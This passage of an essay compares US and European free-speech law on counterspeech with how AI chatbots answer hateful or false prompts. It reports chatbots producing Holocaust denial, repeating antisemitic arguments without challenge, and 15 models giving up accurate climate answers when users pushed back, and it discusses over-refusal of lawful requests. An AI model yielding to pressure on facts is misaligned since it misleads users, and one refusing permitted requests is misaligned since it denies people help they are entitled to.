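# Counterspeech or refusal: free-speech law and AI policies on harmful content

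## The question and a chatbot's options

Counterspeech is speech that answers hateful, false or dangerous speech instead of suppressing it. In American law, the counterspeech doctrine holds that government should not suppress speech when more speech could counter its harm. The doctrine goes back to 1927, when US Supreme Court Justice Louis Brandeis wrote that the remedy for falsehood, if there is time for discussion, is "more speech, not enforced silence". David Hudson, in Middle Tennessee State University's First Amendment encyclopedia, derives the doctrine from the theory that audiences can weigh competing ideas for themselves and will hopefully follow the better one.

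AI chatbot developers face a version of the same choice. People type hateful, false and dangerous things into chatbots, and developers decide in advance, through training and written policy, how their models will respond. A model can argue back or decline. The American preference for argument over suppression seems to favor arguing back, though Brandeis had in mind citizens who reply to a speaker. Chatbot users often want the model to write the speech that other people would then have to answer.

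### Terms

Scholars and campaigners disagree about what counts as counterspeech. The Future of Free Speech's *A toolkit on using counterspeech to tackle online hate speech* collects several definitions. The Dangerous Speech Project, a nonprofit that studies speech liable to turn one group violently against another, counts "any direct response to hateful or harmful speech that seeks to undermine it". A feminist essay that replies to no particular misogynist falls outside that definition. Nadine Strossen, a former president of the American Civil Liberties Union, would include the essay because she counts any speech that might reduce the harm of hate speech, including education. Under the narrower definition, a chatbot engages in counterspeech only when it responds directly to hateful or harmful speech, while under Strossen's, a history lesson about the Holocaust also qualifies, regardless of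 who asked for it or why.

Hate speech has no agreed definition, but it is roughly speech that attacks people for a trait such as race or religion. Much of Europe treats it as a legal category, while free-speech law in the United States protects it, according to *Multilingual Hate Speech Detection and Counterspeech Generation* (Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity, 2026). A sentence that is lawful in New York can therefore be a crime in Paris, and this difference already affects chatbots. In November 2025, France opened an investigation into Grok, the chatbot of Elon Musk's company xAI, after it produced Holocaust denial in French, according to Swindle's *ADL Ranks Grok as the Worst AI Chatbot at Detecting Antisemitism*. The EU's Digital Services Act (DSA) also imposes duties on online platforms and search engines.

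Three more terms need definitions because people use them loosely. A *refusal* is a response in which the model declines to supply what the user asked for, with or without giving a reason. *Engagement* is a response to the substance of a harmful or contested prompt. *Rebuttal* is engagement that gives evidence or argument against the harmful or false claim.

### Five requests

"Harmful prompt" covers a great deal. Consider five users:

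- **A** tells the chatbot that the Holocaust is an invention.
- **B** asks what Holocaust deniers argue.
- **C** wants a leaflet denying the Holocaust, to post online.
- **D** wants messages to intimidate a Holocaust survivor, whom he names.
- **E** wants help planning an attack.

A model can respond to any of these requests in more than two ways. The leaflet request (C) illustrates the full range, listed here from least help to most.

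| Response | What the model does | Its reply to the leaflet request |
|---|---|---|
| Silent refusal | Declines and gives no reason | One line: it can't help with that |
| Refusal with a reason | Declines and explains why | It won't write denial, because denial is false and hurts survivors |
| Safe completion | Gives as much help as its developer judges safe and leaves out the dangerous part | A general description of denial literature, with no text fit to post |
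| Answer with correction | Takes up the claim and gives evidence against it | The deniers' main claims, each with the documents and testimony that refute it |
| Neutral account | Describes a view, attributes it to the people who hold it and gives no verdict | A summary of what deniers claim |
| Full compliance | Supplies what the user asked for | The leaflet |

Where a response falls on the range depends on the request. A neutral account gives the user who asks what deniers argue (B) everything he asked for, but it is much less than the would-be leafleteer wants. Refusing to answer the first user at all would be over-refusal, which means refusing a lawful request that would do little or no harm to answer.

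Models today mostly give a reason when they refuse. In *You Shouldn't Have Asked*, Li, Wang and colleagues (2026) sent 200 harmful prompts to each of 16 models. They used another model to classify the 3,200 replies, after checking its labels against human labels on a sample of 100. The models complied fully in 17% of cases, complied partly in 4% and refused in 77%. In the remaining 2%, a safety filter blocked the request before any reply appeared. The models gave no reason in 23% of refusals. In another 70% they gave an ethical reason, calling the request harmful, illegal or wrong, and in only 6% they cited the developer's rules. Most of the refusals without a reason came from three older models. GPT-4o, for example, gave no reason in 92% of its refusals, while Claude Opus 4.6 gave an ethical reason in 92%.

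The term "safe completion" comes from *From Hard Refusals to Safe-Completions* (Yuan, Sriskandarajah and colleagues, 2025), which describes how OpenAI trained GPT-5 to give such answers. In the paper's example, someone who asks about the most effective strategies of car thieves gets a broad overview of commonly known methods but no working instructions. This approach suits questions where the danger lies in the detail, but it suits a request for a denial leaflet less well because the whole leaflet is the problem.

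Users prefer some of these responses to others, though it is unclear how much weight developers should give those preferences. In *Let Them Down Easy!*, Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025) assigned 480 people benign or malicious motives for a set of questions and had them rate five kinds of reply: a flat refusal, a refusal with an explanation, a redirection to related safe information, a deliberately vague partial answer and full compliance. People liked full compliance best, whatever their assigned motive, and the vague partial answer second best. The vague answer cut negative reactions by more than half compared with a flat refusal. Because even people assigned malicious motives preferred full compliance, satisfaction ratings cannot show whether a reply to a malicious user is a good one. The study also did not test replies that corrected users or argued with them.

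### Engaging without rebutting

An answer with correction, a neutral account and full compliance are all engagement, but only the first is rebuttal. Researchers who measure refusal usually sort replies in other ways, which is partly why this distinction is easy to miss. *Refuse without Refusal* (2026) counts a reply as compliance if it addresses the user's intent through reasoning or explanation, even if the request rests on a false assumption. A model that answers the denier (A) with the evidence from the camps is therefore classified the same way as a model that writes the leaflet. Li and colleagues classify replies by whether the model delivered what the user requested. Under their rules, a model that declined to write the leaflet but supplied the real history would be non-compliant. It would also be marked as having carried out an alternative, as 39% of refusals were. Neither compliance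 rate measures how often a model rebuts a user's claim.

A refusal can also be a form of counterspeech. Safdari Fesaghandis and Maity list denouncing among the recognized kinds of counterspeech, along with presenting facts, asking questions, pointing out hypocrisy and using humor. A model that turns down the request for the leaflet and calls it hateful has denounced it, but has not given the user any reason to think that the Holocaust happened. The ethics-based refusals that now dominate often judge the request in this way without addressing the claim.

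Tests have found chatbots both supplying arguments for harmful claims and rebutting them. The Anti-Defamation League (ADL), an American organization that fights antisemitism, ran more than 25,000 chats with six leading models between August and October 2025. According to ADL's *Six Leading AI Models Show Varied Ability to Detect and Counter Antisemitism* (2026), the models did worst when researchers asked them to summarize documents. On these tasks, some models supplied arguments for hateful theories, such as the claim that Jews control the financial system, without countering them or indicating that they were harmful. *We tested how AI chatbots would handle foreign propaganda* (Huo, 2026) describes a test by the US broadcaster NPR in which popular chatbots mostly debunked falsehoods spread by China, Iran and Russia.

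A chatbot can also abandon its rebuttal later in the conversation. IBTimes UK's *All 15 AI Models Eventually Agreed with False Climate Claims* (2026) covers research backed by UNESCO and University College London in which 15 models gave accurate answers about the climate, then gave them up when users pushed back. Someone who graded only the first replies would have counted those conversations as successful rebuttals.

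### What changes from the denier to the attacker

Of the cases listed, the user who calls the Holocaust an invention (A) is closest to Brandeis's, because a person has said something false and someone else can answer. But the model's reply reaches only the person who made the claim.

The user who asks what deniers argue (B) has asserted nothing. He may be a teacher, or a student who saw the claims online and wants to know what is wrong with them, so scolding him would misread the question. But an answer that only recites the deniers' arguments may leave him half persuaded. The case for adding a correction is therefore strong, and it has little to do with whether to suppress anyone's speech, because the only speech at issue is the model's own answer.

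If the model writes the leaflet (C), it becomes the author, and the readers are strangers who will never see the conversation. If it adds a correction underneath, the user can delete the correction and post the rest. The model can still rebut the claim in the conversation, but the rebuttal reaches only the user and not the people the leaflet could mislead. To protect them, the model has to withhold the text.

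The intimidating messages (D) are meant for one reader, who already knows what happened to her. They work by frightening her, which they can do even if she doesn't believe them. The attack plan (E) has no audience to persuade. If the plan is sound, it does its damage whatever anyone believes about the Holocaust or anything else.

The harm in A, B and C happens mainly when somebody comes to believe a falsehood, or believes it more firmly, and may act on it. Argument can interrupt this kind of harm. The book *Counterspeech* (2024) describes counterspeech as, at its core, an attempt to persuade people exposed to hate speech, especially where that exposure might lead them to hurt others. In D and E the harm happens differently, and the only beliefs a model could try to change are the user's own. It might talk an angry man out of his plan, which would be well worth doing, but it could do that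 while refusing to help with the plan.

Defenders of counterspeech generally accept a limit of this kind. FIRE, the Foundation for Individual Rights and Expression, a US free-speech group, has published the view that free-speech principles permit punishment where speech has a tight and direct causal link to specific, serious and imminent harm. Yuan and colleagues set a similar limit in product policy. For wrongdoing, OpenAI's test is whether a response would materially lower the barrier to a harmful act, so it concerns practical help, not persuasion. If a user announces that he wants to blow up a building, the model should decline courteously, even if the information he wants is general enough that the policy would otherwise allow it.

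The distinction is less clear than it looks in the letters. A survivor who comes across the leaflet can suffer from it without believing any of it. According to the MTSU encyclopedia entry, critics of the doctrine hold that some speech, including hate speech, is too harmful for counterspeech alone to be an adequate response. *Understanding Counterspeech for Online Harm Mitigation* (Chung, Abercrombie and colleagues, 2024) describes two purposes of counterspeech, which are to challenge the people who spread hate and to show support to their targets. A model that rebuts a denier in a private chat may do the first very well, but it doesn't show survivors support because they never hear of the rebuttal.

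### Three positions

Most of the disagreement is about A, B and C, and three positions are available:

- **Engage.** The model should take up hateful and false prompts and rebut them, because argument can weaken a bad idea and silence leaves it alone.
- **Refuse.** The model should decline to produce hateful or false material, because whatever it writes adds to the supply and someone can always strip out the caveats.
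- **Sort by request.** The model should help by default, and withhold all or part of an answer only for requests of certain kinds.

Few people hold any of these positions in a pure form. Natalie Alkiviadou, a researcher at The Future of Free Speech, argues for confronting hateful speech directly, by "persuasion rather than punishment", but she is arguing against takedowns and bans on social media, and applying her argument to a chatbot takes a further step. The ADL gave the six models it tested a request close to the leaflet one, asking them to summarize an article that denied the Holocaust and to provide talking points in support. It gave higher scores to models that refused and explained why, Daniel Kelley of the ADL says in JNS's *‘Early enough’ to stop artificial intelligence from having social media’s Jew-hatred problem*. Kelley also wants models to push back on the harmful ideas in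 such prompts, so the ADL is asking for both refusal and rebuttal.

OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025), the company's published account of how its models should behave, requires them to follow instructions except in specific categories that call for refusal or safe completion. The company's *Sharing the latest Model Spec* includes a full list of the reasons for refusing and a commitment to "intellectual freedom", the freedom to explore and debate ideas without arbitrary restrictions.

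These positions differ partly on principle. The doctrine restrains governments, not companies like OpenAI. A user whose chatbot won't write his leaflet is still free to write it himself, so anyone who uses the doctrine to argue for engagement has to explain why reasons for restraining a state should also guide a company.

The remaining disputes are factual. One is whether rebuttal changes minds. Buerger (2024), in *Counterspeech*, points out that Brandeis cited no basis for his famous remedy, and that the platform executives who have since promoted counterspeech cite none either. There is now some evidence from chatbots that rebuttal can work. ADL's *Short Dialogues with AI Reduce Belief in Antisemitic Conspiracy Theories* presents a study in which fact-based conversations with a trained chatbot durably reduced such beliefs. The other dispute is whether the chatbots people ordinarily use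 will rebut claims as dependably as one prepared for an experiment. If they give way under pressure, as the 15 models in the climate research did, a developer that chose engagement would sometimes find its model endorsing the claim it was meant to rebut.

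## How US courts came to prefer rebuttal to suppression

The First Amendment forbids the government to abridge the freedom of speech, but until 1919 it gave speakers little protection in court. Rabban (2020) describes a "pervasive hostility" to free-speech claims in those years. Judges let officials keep supposedly immoral material out of the mail and forbid speeches on public property, and the Supreme Court usually rejected free-speech claims unanimously. The preference for rebuttal began with two justices, Oliver Wendell Holmes and Louis Brandeis, who could not yet win a majority for it.

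### Holmes and Brandeis

In August 1918 a few Russian immigrants in New York scattered leaflets that denounced the US for sending troops to Russia and called for a general strike. Prosecutors charged them under the Sedition Act of 1918, which punished a wide range of dissent, and a judge sentenced them to up to twenty years in prison. In *Abrams v. United States* (1919) the Supreme Court upheld the convictions under its "clear and present danger" test, according to the National Constitution Center.

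Holmes had written that test earlier the same year, yet he dissented, and Brandeis joined him. According to the First Amendment Encyclopedia's *Abrams v. United States*, he saw no immediate danger in the "silly" leaflets of an "unknown man". He argued more broadly that a society best reaches the good it wants by "free trade in ideas". He allowed an exception, quoted by Solomon in *History Speaks*, for speech so threatening that "an immediate check is required to save the country". Short of that, Holmes would leave "the correction of evil counsels to time". He did not say who should answer the leaflets, but assumed that better ideas would emerge and that the government had only to wait.

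Brandeis was more specific about how the correcting would happen. Charlotte Anita Whitney had helped organize the Communist Labor Party of California, and a jury convicted her under a state law against groups that advocated violence for political ends. In *Whitney v. California* (1927), the Court deferred to the state legislature and upheld her conviction. Brandeis voted with the majority because Whitney had not properly raised the question of danger at her trial. Fornieri observes in *Whitney v. California* that Brandeis's separate opinion, which Holmes joined, otherwise "reads more like a dissent".

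Brandeis qualified the opinion's line about "more speech, not enforced silence". He wrote that no danger from speech is clear and present unless it may strike "before there is opportunity for full discussion" (Milestone Documents, *Whitney v. California*), so the state may act when discussion would come too late. He added that even an imminent harm does not justify a ban unless it is "relatively serious" (First Amendment Watch, *History Speaks*). A state could not, for example, suppress a speech merely because it was about to cause a minor trespass.

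Holmes and Brandeis trusted discussion for different reasons. The American Institute in Taiwan's *Introduction to the Court Opinion on the Whitney v. California Case* contrasts Holmes's fairly abstract market of ideas with Brandeis's concern for democracy, in which citizens have a duty to take part in governing. Blasi (2000), in *Brandeis and the First Amendment*, reads Brandeis's faith in "more speech" as a view about character. On that reading, a people that suppresses ideas out of fear becomes passive, and Brandeis thought an "inert people" was the greatest menace to freedom.

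If false ideas regularly beat true ones in open competition, Holmes's argument is seriously weakened. That would do less damage to Brandeis's argument, because he valued debate itself as well as its result. Buerger's complaint that Brandeis cited no basis for his remedy is therefore fair, but it doesn't refute all of Brandeis's argument.

### Hateful speech

Neither defendant had attacked people for their race or religion. When such a case reached the Court in 1952, rebuttal played no part in the decision. Joseph Beauharnais, who ran a white-supremacist group in Chicago, had distributed leaflets urging the city to stop Black people from moving into white neighborhoods and accusing them of rape, robbery and other crimes. Illinois fined him $200 under a law against publications that portrayed a racial or religious group as criminal or depraved. In *Beauharnais v. Illinois* the Court upheld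 the conviction five to four. Justice Felix Frankfurter reasoned that states had always punished libels on individuals, that Illinois could extend the idea to groups, and that libel lay outside the First Amendment. He therefore did not need to ask whether the leaflets posed a clear and present danger or could have been rebutted.

The Court has never overruled *Beauharnais*, but it has removed most of the decision's legal basis. In *New York Times v. Sullivan* (1964) it brought libel within the First Amendment. In 1978 the federal appeals court in Chicago struck down ordinances that Skokie, a suburb where many Holocaust survivors lived, had passed to keep out a Nazi march. The judges doubted that *Beauharnais* would still be decided the same way. A prosecutor who relied on *Beauharnais* today to charge the author of a Holocaust-denial leaflet would very probably lose.

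*Brandenburg v. Ohio* (1969) is a large part of the reason. Clarence Brandenburg, a Ku Klux Klan leader, invited a television reporter to film a rally where hooded men, some of them armed, burned a cross. In his speech he said that "revengeance" might be necessary if the government kept suppressing white people. Ohio convicted him under a law much like the one California had used against Whitney. The Supreme Court unanimously reversed the conviction and overruled *Whitney*. Under its new rule, as the National Constitution Center summarizes it, a state can generally punish speech only if the speaker is trying to bring about immediate lawbreaking and is likely to succeed.

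*Brandenburg* is connected to rebuttal by its requirement of immediacy, although the short, unsigned opinion never mentions rebuttal. If listeners are not about to act, other people have time to talk them out of it, and the state no longer has a reason to step in. The Court thus turned Brandeis's reason for patience into a test that prosecutors have to meet.

*Matal v. Tam* (2017) dealt with offensive speech that nobody feared would lead to violence. Simon Tam wanted to reclaim a slur by registering the name of his Asian American rock band, The Slants, as a trademark. The trademark office refused under a law that barred disparaging marks. All eight justices who took part found the law unconstitutional, and none recognized an exception for hate speech. Justice Samuel Alito, writing on this point for four of them, agreed that speech demeaning people for their race or religion is hateful but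 said that the Constitution protects it. Justice Anthony Kennedy, writing for the other four, warned that officials could turn a power to punish offensive speech against minorities and dissenters. He wrote that society had to rely instead on "free and open discussion".

Kennedy distrusted the official who would decide which speech was hateful. His argument therefore does not depend on anyone refuting a slur, and it applies even if rebuttal seldom works.

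### Rebuttal as the less restrictive means

In other cases the Court has asked directly whether more speech could achieve a law's purpose. Willingboro, a New Jersey township, banned "For Sale" signs on lawns because its council feared that white homeowners who saw them would think their neighbors were fleeing as Black families moved in, and would sell in a panic. In *Linmark Associates v. Willingboro* (1977), the Court accepted that integrated housing was an important goal but struck down the ban because the township had not shown that panic selling was under way or that the ban would reduce it. Quoting Brandeis, Justice Thurgood Marshall added that the township could use more speech, such as publicizing how many white residents were staying, and could use "Not for Sale" signs to do so.

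The for-sale signs in Willingboro were accurate. Counterspeech there meant that the government was to give residents more information so that they would draw a different conclusion. This is a broader idea of counterspeech than one citizen refuting another's lie.

Courts today mostly consider rebuttal as part of *strict scrutiny*, the test for laws that restrict speech because of its content. Courts presume that such a law is unconstitutional. The government must prove that the law serves a compelling interest, such as fair elections, and is the least restrictive way to protect that interest. If public argument, fact-checking or the government's own publicity would protect the interest well enough, a ban restricts more speech than necessary and fails the test.

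The argument is powerful because the government has to show that rebuttal wouldn't work, while a challenger doesn't have to show that it would. Governments seldom pass the full strict-scrutiny test. Alliance Defending Freedom's *Answering Brief of Appellees Rumble Inc., Rumble Canada Inc., The Babylon Bee* (2026), which challenges a California law, cites a 2025 Supreme Court opinion for the point that the Court has only once upheld a law burdening First Amendment rights under strict scrutiny, in a national-security case.

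U.S. Supreme Court justices made their fullest use of the argument for rebuttal in *United States v. Alvarez* (2012). Xavier Alvarez, a member of a California water board who had never served in the military, told a public meeting that he held the Medal of Honor, the highest American military decoration. Prosecutors charged him under the Stolen Valor Act, which made it a crime to lie about military honors. Justice Kennedy agreed that the government had a compelling interest in protecting the medal's integrity, but he found that the government had not shown, and could not show, why counterspeech would fail to protect it.

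Kennedy pointed to what had happened to Alvarez. People already took Alvarez for a phony before the FBI began to investigate, according to the passage in *Instant Analysis* (2012) on Josh Blackman's blog. Once the lie became public, internet users ridiculed him, newspapers reported it and a fellow board member called for his resignation. Kennedy thought the outrage could "reawaken and reinforce the public's respect for the Medal", as quoted by U.S. Courts. The government could also publish a database of real medal winners, so that anyone could check a claim in a minute or so. The First Amendment Encyclopedia's *United States v. Alvarez* describes the database as Kennedy's less restrictive alternative.

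Kennedy's reasoning in *Alvarez* never had a majority, which makes the case weaker authority than people who quote it often suppose. Six justices found the Act unconstitutional, but only three joined his opinion, as Media Coalition records. Justices Stephen Breyer and Elena Kagan applied a less demanding test, though Breyer also thought accurate information would normally counteract lies of this kind. Alito wrote for the three dissenters that the Act presented "no risk at all that valuable speech will be suppressed", and even Alvarez's lawyer could not name a truthful statement it might deter.

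It was also an easy case for rebuttal because the claim was simple, an official record could disprove it, and the man who made it held public office, so reporters had a reason to check it. The same reasoning is harder to apply to a rumor about an obscure person or a fake video that looks real.

### When an answer is possible

Brandeis's sentence opens with the condition "If there be time". How much time there is depends on what the listeners may do next. There is almost none when a crowd outside a jail hears a call to drag out a prisoner, but plenty when people read a pamphlet that recommends revolution. *Brandenburg* draws the line between these two cases.

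To work, a rebuttal must also reach the people who heard the original speech, and they must be able to weigh it. In Willingboro, the township could write to the same homeowners who saw the signs. News of Alvarez's lie and of its exposure spread together. But when a swindler telephones a pensioner, nobody else is on the line to answer him. Brandeis also took a generous view of listeners, writing of "courageous, self-reliant men" who trusted free reasoning. His remedy is less reliable when the audience is frightened or will not listen to the other side. Experiments are needed to find out whether real audiences change their minds.

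Rebuttal also requires someone who is able to deliver it, which the Court considered in *Gertz v. Robert Welch, Inc.* (1974). Elmer Gertz was a Chicago lawyer who represented the family of a young man killed by a policeman. A magazine of the far-right John Birch Society called him a "Leninist" and accused him of helping to frame the officer. The Court had already ruled in *Sullivan* that public officials who sue for libel must prove that the publisher knew the statement was false or recklessly disregarded whether it was. It now refused to impose the same burden on private people like Gertz, who had to prove only some fault, such as carelessness.

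Justice Lewis Powell's explanation for the Court relied partly on counterspeech. He wrote that the first remedy of any victim of defamation is to contradict the lie, and that public figures usually have far better access to "the channels of effective communication" than private people do. A senator can call a press conference, but a lawyer little known outside Chicago usually cannot, so the law gives the lawyer more help. Powell conceded in a footnote that rebuttal seldom undoes the damage for anyone, because "the truth rarely catches up with a lie".

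In *Gertz*, Powell also separated opinions from facts. He left the correction of bad opinions to "the competition of other ideas", but denied that false statements of fact had any constitutional value of their own. The Court moved away from this view in *Alvarez*. The Digital Media Law Project (2012) called Powell's sentence about false statements "troublesome" and noted that the Court now recognized that falsehood is not always without merit. After *Alvarez*, the government needs more than a statement's falsity to punish the speaker.

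### Speech that courts do not leave to rebuttal

The First Amendment gives some kinds of speech much less protection or none, and for these, courts don't ask whether rebuttal would have been enough. The Supreme Court calls these categories "well-defined and narrowly limited" and has refused to add new ones merely because the speech seems to do more harm than good. Five of the categories are relevant here.

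*Brandenburg* defines **incitement** as speech that is intended to produce imminent lawless action and is likely to do so. This definition follows directly from Brandeis's condition that there be time for discussion.

**True threats** are statements that convey a serious intention to commit violence against a person or group. In *Virginia v. Black* (2003), the Court explained that banning them protects people from the fear of violence as well as from violence itself. Rebuttal cannot remove that fear, because the fear does not come from a mistake that someone could correct. Since *Counterman v. Colorado* (2023), prosecutors have had to prove that the speaker at least consciously disregarded the risk that others would take his words as a threat.

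**Defamation** is a false statement of fact that damages a particular person's reputation. In *Gertz*, the Supreme Court still considered counterspeech, but as a reason to give some victims less legal protection than others.

**Fraud** requires that someone rely on a lie and suffer a loss as a result. Usually the victim has handed over the money before anyone can correct the lie. After *Alvarez*, Congress rewrote the Stolen Valor Act along these lines in 2013. It now punishes people who lie about medals to obtain money, property or another tangible benefit.

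**Speech integral to crime** covers words used to commit or assist a crime, such as an offer to hire a killer or an agreement to conspire. It can extend to published instructions. In *Rice v. Paladin Enterprises* (1997), a federal appeals court let the families of three murder victims sue the publisher of a contract-killing manual. The murderer had followed the manual, and published criticism of it could not have protected the victims. The publisher had conceded, for the purposes of the case, that it intended criminals to use the book.

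Holocaust denial and racist abuse are not on the list, so they lose protection only when they take one of the listed forms, for instance when an abusive message is also a threat.

### California's law on election deepfakes

*Kohls v. Bonta* applied this body of law to media made with AI. Judge John Mendez of the U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California recounted how the dispute began in his *Order Granting Plaintiff's Motion for Preliminary Injunction* (2024). In July 2024 Christopher Kohls, who posts political satire as "Mr. Reagan", published a mock campaign ad in which an imitation of Kamala Harris's voice called her "the ultimate diversity hire". Elon Musk's post sharing the ad drew more than 100 million views. Governor Gavin Newsom responded that manipulating a voice in this way should be illegal. On September 17 he signed two bills on election deepfakes, and Kohls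 sued the same day.

One of the bills, AB 2839, barred people from knowingly and maliciously distributing certain election material that a reasonable person would take for an authentic recording. It covered digitally altered media that falsely showed a candidate saying or doing something, if the material was "reasonably likely" to harm the candidate's reputation or electoral prospects. The ban applied for 120 days before an election, and anyone who received the material could sue. The bill exempted satire that carried a label in type at least as large as the largest text in the video.

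On October 2, 2024, Mendez granted a preliminary injunction, which stops officials from enforcing a law while a case proceeds. He quoted Brandeis and reasoned chiefly that counterspeech is a less restrictive alternative to prohibiting videos like Kohls's. He added that libel, privacy and copyright law already gave injured people a remedy, and that a narrower labeling rule might survive. He called the blocked provisions "a hammer instead of a scalpel" (Associated Press, 2024), but left in force the part of the law on audio-only material, as The Washington Stand reported.

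Mendez gave final judgment on August 29, 2025, by which time the satirical site The Babylon Bee and a lawyer, Kelly Chang Rickert, had joined the case. In the *Order Granting Plaintiffs' Motion for Summary Judgment* (U.S. District Court for the Eastern District of California, 2025), he found that AB 2839 treated speech differently according to its topic, viewpoint and speaker. It punished deepfakes that could hurt a candidate but not ones that could help. He then rejected California's comparison of the law to the exceptions for defamation and fraud. Defamation law compensates for actual damage to reputation, whereas AB 2839 punished material that was only likely to do harm, including vague harm to "electoral prospects". Fraud requires someone to rely on a lie and be harmed by it, and AB 2839 required neither. It also let almost any viewer sue, not only the person depicted.

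The court therefore applied strict scrutiny. Mendez agreed that California's aim was important enough. He accepted that deepfakes can mislead voters and noted the robocalls, apparently in President Joe Biden's voice, that told people in New Hampshire not to vote in the 2024 primary. But he found that California had less restrictive ways to pursue that aim. It could have limited the law to lies that actually interfere with voting, he wrote, or to checkable falsehoods about when, where and how to vote. It could also have paid for public education about AI, or encouraged fact-checking and counterspeech.

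California's expert said that political deepfakes are "sticky" and spread too fast for governments to counteract. The plaintiffs' expert replied that people were already using "scalable solutions", including Grok and Community Notes, which lets X users attach corrections to posts. Mendez ruled for the plaintiffs because California had offered "no substantial evidence" that less restrictive measures would be unworkable or ineffective. He cited the rule that the state must show that the alternatives would fail, "not simply that the chosen route is easier".

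A federal judge has counted a chatbot among the reasons a state may not ban political deepfakes. He found that California had failed to prove that Grok and Community Notes couldn't correct people's beliefs about the Harris video or any other, but he did not find that either had done so. The uncertainty counted against California because the First Amendment starts from distrust of government. Less than three months later, France was investigating Grok over Holocaust denial. The investigation doesn't make the ruling wrong, since Grok was only one of several alternatives, but the case is poor evidence that chatbots reliably rebut falsehoods.

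The judgment protects only the people who sued. California did not appeal it, according to Alliance Defending Freedom, which represents several of the plaintiffs. The appeal now before the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, concerns the other bill, AB 2655, which required large platforms to remove or label deceptive election material. Mendez struck down AB 2655 under Section 230, the federal statute that shields platforms from liability for what their users post, and did not rule on the First Amendment. In their March 2026 brief, the plaintiffs ask the appeals court to uphold the result on First Amendment grounds as well, and they list counterspeech among the less restrictive alternatives. The court could take up that question or decide the case under Section 230 without ruling on the First Amendment. The brief is the latest step in the timeline kept by Kohls's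 lawyers, the Hamilton Lincoln Law Institute's *Kohls v. Bonta* (2024).

Other judges have ruled similarly. In January 2026, Judge Shanlyn Park struck down a Hawaii law against recklessly distributing deceptive election media, according to The Volokh Conspiracy's *Hawaii Deceptive Election-Related Deepfake Disclaimer Requirement Struck Down* (2026). Acts Social reported that Park found Hawaii, too, had not used the least restrictive means. In September, a third federal judge, Susan Watters, held that another election deepfake law violated the First Amendment, according to Hansen's *Federal judge says AI deepfake election law violates First Amendment*. Other courts do not have to follow these rulings because they all came from trial courts.

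### The five requests under the doctrine

The conditions for rebuttal can be applied to the five users in the previous section without settling the separate dispute over whether a chatbot's output is protected speech.

The man who calls the Holocaust an invention (A) meets all of them. Nothing suggests that he is about to act, he is present to hear the answer, and the model can reply to him directly. American law would also not let a government punish him, because his false claim about history doesn't defame, defraud or threaten anybody.

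Brandeis expected "the processes of education" to avert the evil. That remedy depends on people like the user who asks what deniers argue (B), because nobody can refute an argument without knowing what it is. A law against explaining denial would hamper the people who want to rebut it.

The leaflet (C) resembles the one Beauharnais handed out, and after *Brandenburg* its author would very probably go unpunished. The doctrine leaves it to historians, survivors and anyone else to answer him. They have time to do so, but they may not know the leaflet exists or have a way to reach the people who read it. If the leaflet names a living survivor and says that she invented her story, it may also be defamation. Like Gertz, she would be a private person without a press office to answer for her.

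Rebuttal does not protect the survivor (D), whether the messages sent to her are threats or only cruel. They are true threats if they convey an intention to hurt her and the sender knows or disregards how she will take them. Cruel messages that fall short of that may be lawful in some circumstances, although harassment laws can apply to repeated ones.

The attack plan (E) shows why time for discussion is not enough on its own to protect speech. If the attack is a month away, there is plenty of time for discussion, and *Brandenburg* would protect someone who merely argued in general terms that such attacks were justified. But this user wants help with a crime he means to commit, and a person who knowingly supplied working instructions for it could be guilty of aiding the attack.

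## How European hate-speech law and the DSA treat chatbots

Someone who handed out a leaflet denying the Holocaust would very probably go unpunished in the United States but could go to prison in Germany or France. Prosecutors there would not have to show that a reader was about to act on the leaflet or that historians had no time to answer it. European law treats rebuttal mostly as a supplement to bans. European authorities have begun to apply their rules to chatbots through the DSA and a criminal investigation in Paris.

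### Free expression under the European Convention

The European Convention on Human Rights binds 46 countries, including every member of the EU. Its Article 10 protects freedom of expression, which includes the freedom to receive information. In *Handyside v. United Kingdom* (1976), the European Court of Human Rights held that this freedom extends to ideas that "offend, shock or disturb". But Article 10 lets governments restrict speech by law where that is "necessary in a democratic society" for certain purposes, such as preventing crime or protecting other people's rights. The judges weigh what the speaker said, the setting and the severity of the penalty, and they may ask whether a milder measure would have been enough. Unlike American courts, they don't presume that a law restricting speech by its content is invalid.

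Article 17 denies protection to activity aimed at destroying the rights that the Convention guarantees, so the Strasbourg court can reject a complaint without weighing free expression against other interests. The French philosopher Roger Garaudy published *The Founding Myths of Israeli Politics*, a book that disputed the Nazi genocide of the Jews. French courts gave him suspended prison sentences and fines for denying crimes against humanity, defaming Jews and inciting hatred. In *Garaudy v. France* (2003), the Strasbourg court rejected his complaint as inadmissible. It held that denying the Holocaust "does not constitute historical research akin to a quest for the truth" and that Article 17 barred him from invoking free expression for those passages. The judges therefore did not consider whether historians' replies to the book would have been a sufficient remedy.

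The Strasbourg court considers other denials more fully. Doğu Perinçek, a Turkish politician, told audiences in Switzerland in 2005 that the Armenian genocide was an "international lie". He accepted that massacres had happened but disputed that they were genocide. A Swiss court convicted him, and in *Perinçek v. Switzerland* (2015) the Strasbourg court ruled, by ten votes to seven, that the conviction violated Article 10. It found that he had spoken on a matter of public interest without calling for hatred, and that Switzerland had no history that made his words especially dangerous there.

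The judges in *Perinçek* also explained why countries may still punish Holocaust denial. They relied less on the Holocaust being proven than on the antisemitism and hostility to democracy that denying it implies in countries that experienced Nazi rule. So falsity alone is not enough to justify punishing a speaker under the Convention, a position close to the US Supreme Court's in *Alvarez*. Chatbot developers therefore have no single European rule on "genocide denial" to build into a model.

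### Denial as a crime

The EU set a minimum in 2008 with Framework Decision 2008/913/JHA, which requires member states to criminalize two kinds of public speech. One is inciting violence or hatred against people defined by race, color, religion, descent or national or ethnic origin. The other is condoning, denying or grossly trivializing genocide, crimes against humanity or war crimes against such a group, if the speaker does so in a way likely to incite violence or hatred. Member states may narrow both offences to speech that is threatening, abusive or insulting, or that is likely to disturb public order.

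Section 130 of Germany's Criminal Code makes it a crime, punishable by up to five years in prison, to publicly approve of, deny or play down the Nazi genocide in a way suited to disturbing the public peace. In 1994 Germany's Federal Constitutional Court ruled that Holocaust denial is a demonstrably false statement of fact and so falls outside the freedom of opinion. Justice Powell had taken a similar view of false statements of fact in *Gertz*, but the US Supreme Court later moved away from it.

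France's Gayssot Act of 1990 made it a crime to dispute the Nazi crimes against humanity, punishable by up to a year in prison and a fine of €45,000. The French offence goes further in one respect, because prosecutors don't have to prove that the denial was likely to incite anyone or cause a disturbance.

Both offences depend on publicity. In a private chat with a bot, neither the user's messages nor the bot's answers are normally public, but anyone can read Grok's replies on X.

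### When context and rebuttal matter

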